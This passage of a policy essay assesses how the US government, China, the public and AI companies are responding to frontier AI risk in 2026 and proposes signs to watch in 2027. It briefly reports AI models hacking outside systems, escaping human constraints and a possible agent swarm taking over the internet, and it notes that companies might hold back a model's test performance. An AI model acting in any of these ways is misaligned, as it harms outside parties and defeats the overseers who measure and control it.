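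Altman is right about work that a company can do alone, such as testing its models. But a slowdown that is worthwhile only if everyone joins needs either some legal protection or a law that imposes it. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Clear guidance would remove one of the companies' reasons to wait.

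Some managers may have been closer to denial. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Washington

The White House is also muddling, though it would probably describe its position differently. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. The vice president has said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On the day of the accord, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who had just signed it, called it only "a start".

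Someone who thinks a Chinese lead in AI is more dangerous than an accident at an American company has a coherent reason to keep going fast. This is an argument against slowing down unilaterally, but it does much less to justify leaving out audits or incident reports, which would slow American companies only slightly. The administration is also working with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that fits the competing worry about accidents and that Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

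Congress has moved on to the diagnosis stage. Its members now disagree more about who should test advanced AI and what the government should be able to forbid than about whether the technology is dangerous. Outside groups are also pressing for binding rules. In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups asked for mandatory standards set by the government, not by the companies (ARI, 2026).

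Democrats will control both houses from January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen what their inaction has led to.

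### China

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

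China's economic planning agency has also promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported on 3 November in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to put public chatbots through a security assessment, but those rules mainly cover what a chatbot may say.

This puts China at the start of diagnosis, though the placement is somewhat uncertain because outsiders can't see what its leaders say to one another, and the essay may be partly meant for foreign readers. An official warning also may not mean that action is imminent. Chinese officials called property a grey rhino in 2017 but waited three more years to limit what developers could borrow.

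### The public

In a late September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent thought AI was moving too fast and 8 percent thought it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Even among Republicans, 54 percent thought it was too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

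*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different questions about AI and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. The wording of a question still affects the numbers. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 percent of people chose it, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

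These answers don't suggest a panic. Most people told CBS News they wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, which is roughly Amodei's position. The "online panic" is also hard to measure, because a view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. The public seems to accept the threat without agreeing on a remedy or on who should provide it. In Labow's survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one.

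Concern is also becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, against 29 percent of Republicans. If worrying about AI becomes a sign of party loyalty, Congress will find it harder to override a veto.

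Some campaigners are trying to turn the concern into a lasting demand. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the launch of Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Anthony Downs would expect public interest to fade once people learned what they would have to give up for a slowdown. But unlike many of his examples, AI affects people at work and through their electricity bills, so they may not be able to forget about it.

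### Three diagnoses

In late November Amodei set out what he thought an AI law should contain. He thinks the danger depends mainly on how carefully companies build AI, and that they need time to do it well. His five principles are:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
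3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

A limit on capabilities will be the hardest to enforce because somebody has to measure them. A regulator could use test scores, but companies might hold back a model's performance or argue that the tests are out of date. Computing power is easier to count, but companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit either capabilities or inputs, so it could at least switch if one measure stops working.

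Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing tech executives' manifestos, wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) in response to Amodei's September essay. He believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting AI companies shape their own regulation. Amodei had compared the resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. He adds that if Anthropic's funders pay the evaluators as much as its engineers earn, the evaluators will depend on the industry, and if they are paid much less, they will soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

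The objection applies even more to the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. It applies less to the November essay, in which Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution and asked for mandatory tests. But what Anthropic does also deserves some attention. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described a leaked draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

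Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. But he makes a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), which is that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, careful management of the present methods won't be enough. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

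Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan look for a remedy outside the AI companies and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from an AI-assisted attack, no matter who built the AI. It is also safer from ordinary criminals and power cuts, so the money spent on preparing isn't wasted if the warnings about AI turn out to be wrong.

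Resilience works best against disasters that a society can survive and learn from. It offers less protection against a permanent loss of control, because there may be no second attempt. Speed limits target that danger but do little about the models that criminals already have. These remedies address different parts of the threat, so a government can pay for backup systems in hospitals while it argues over how to regulate AI companies. Incident reporting would help with nearly all of them, because regulators, rival companies and hospitals can all learn from the same accident.

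### What to watch for in 2027

The next year should make it easier to tell which stage each party has reached. These are some of the signs:

| Stage | What people would be doing |
|---|---|
| Denial | Officials or executives dispute that AI agents can do serious harm, or companies stop disclosing incidents |
| Muddling | Companies miss the accord's deadlines or hire auditors who publish nothing, and Congress holds hearings but no votes |
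| Diagnosis | Sponsors merge the rival bills, auditors report specific faults, and regulators agree on how to measure capabilities |
| Panic | After an incident, governments order halts or pass laws within days, without a plan for what happens next |
| Action | A regulator with its own budget and staff can block models, and companies hold back those that fail its tests |

By the end of January, each company that signed the accord should have an auditor and internal standards. Anthropic should also be able to say what it improved while it postponed its next model. Its support for a bill that gives the government power to block releases would be better evidence of its intentions than the essay or the leaked draft.

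Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet covers the period up to September 2027. He gave no probability, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't happen by then. A smaller incident would be better evidence of which stage the response has reached. If a company's agents break into another outsider's systems, everyone can see how soon the company reports it, whether it stops using the model, and whether anyone has the power to make it stop.

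Muddling and action will be the hardest stages to tell apart, because both produce announcements, committees and new rules. A useful check is whether a safety rule has stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do, such as releasing a profitable model on time, and for how long.
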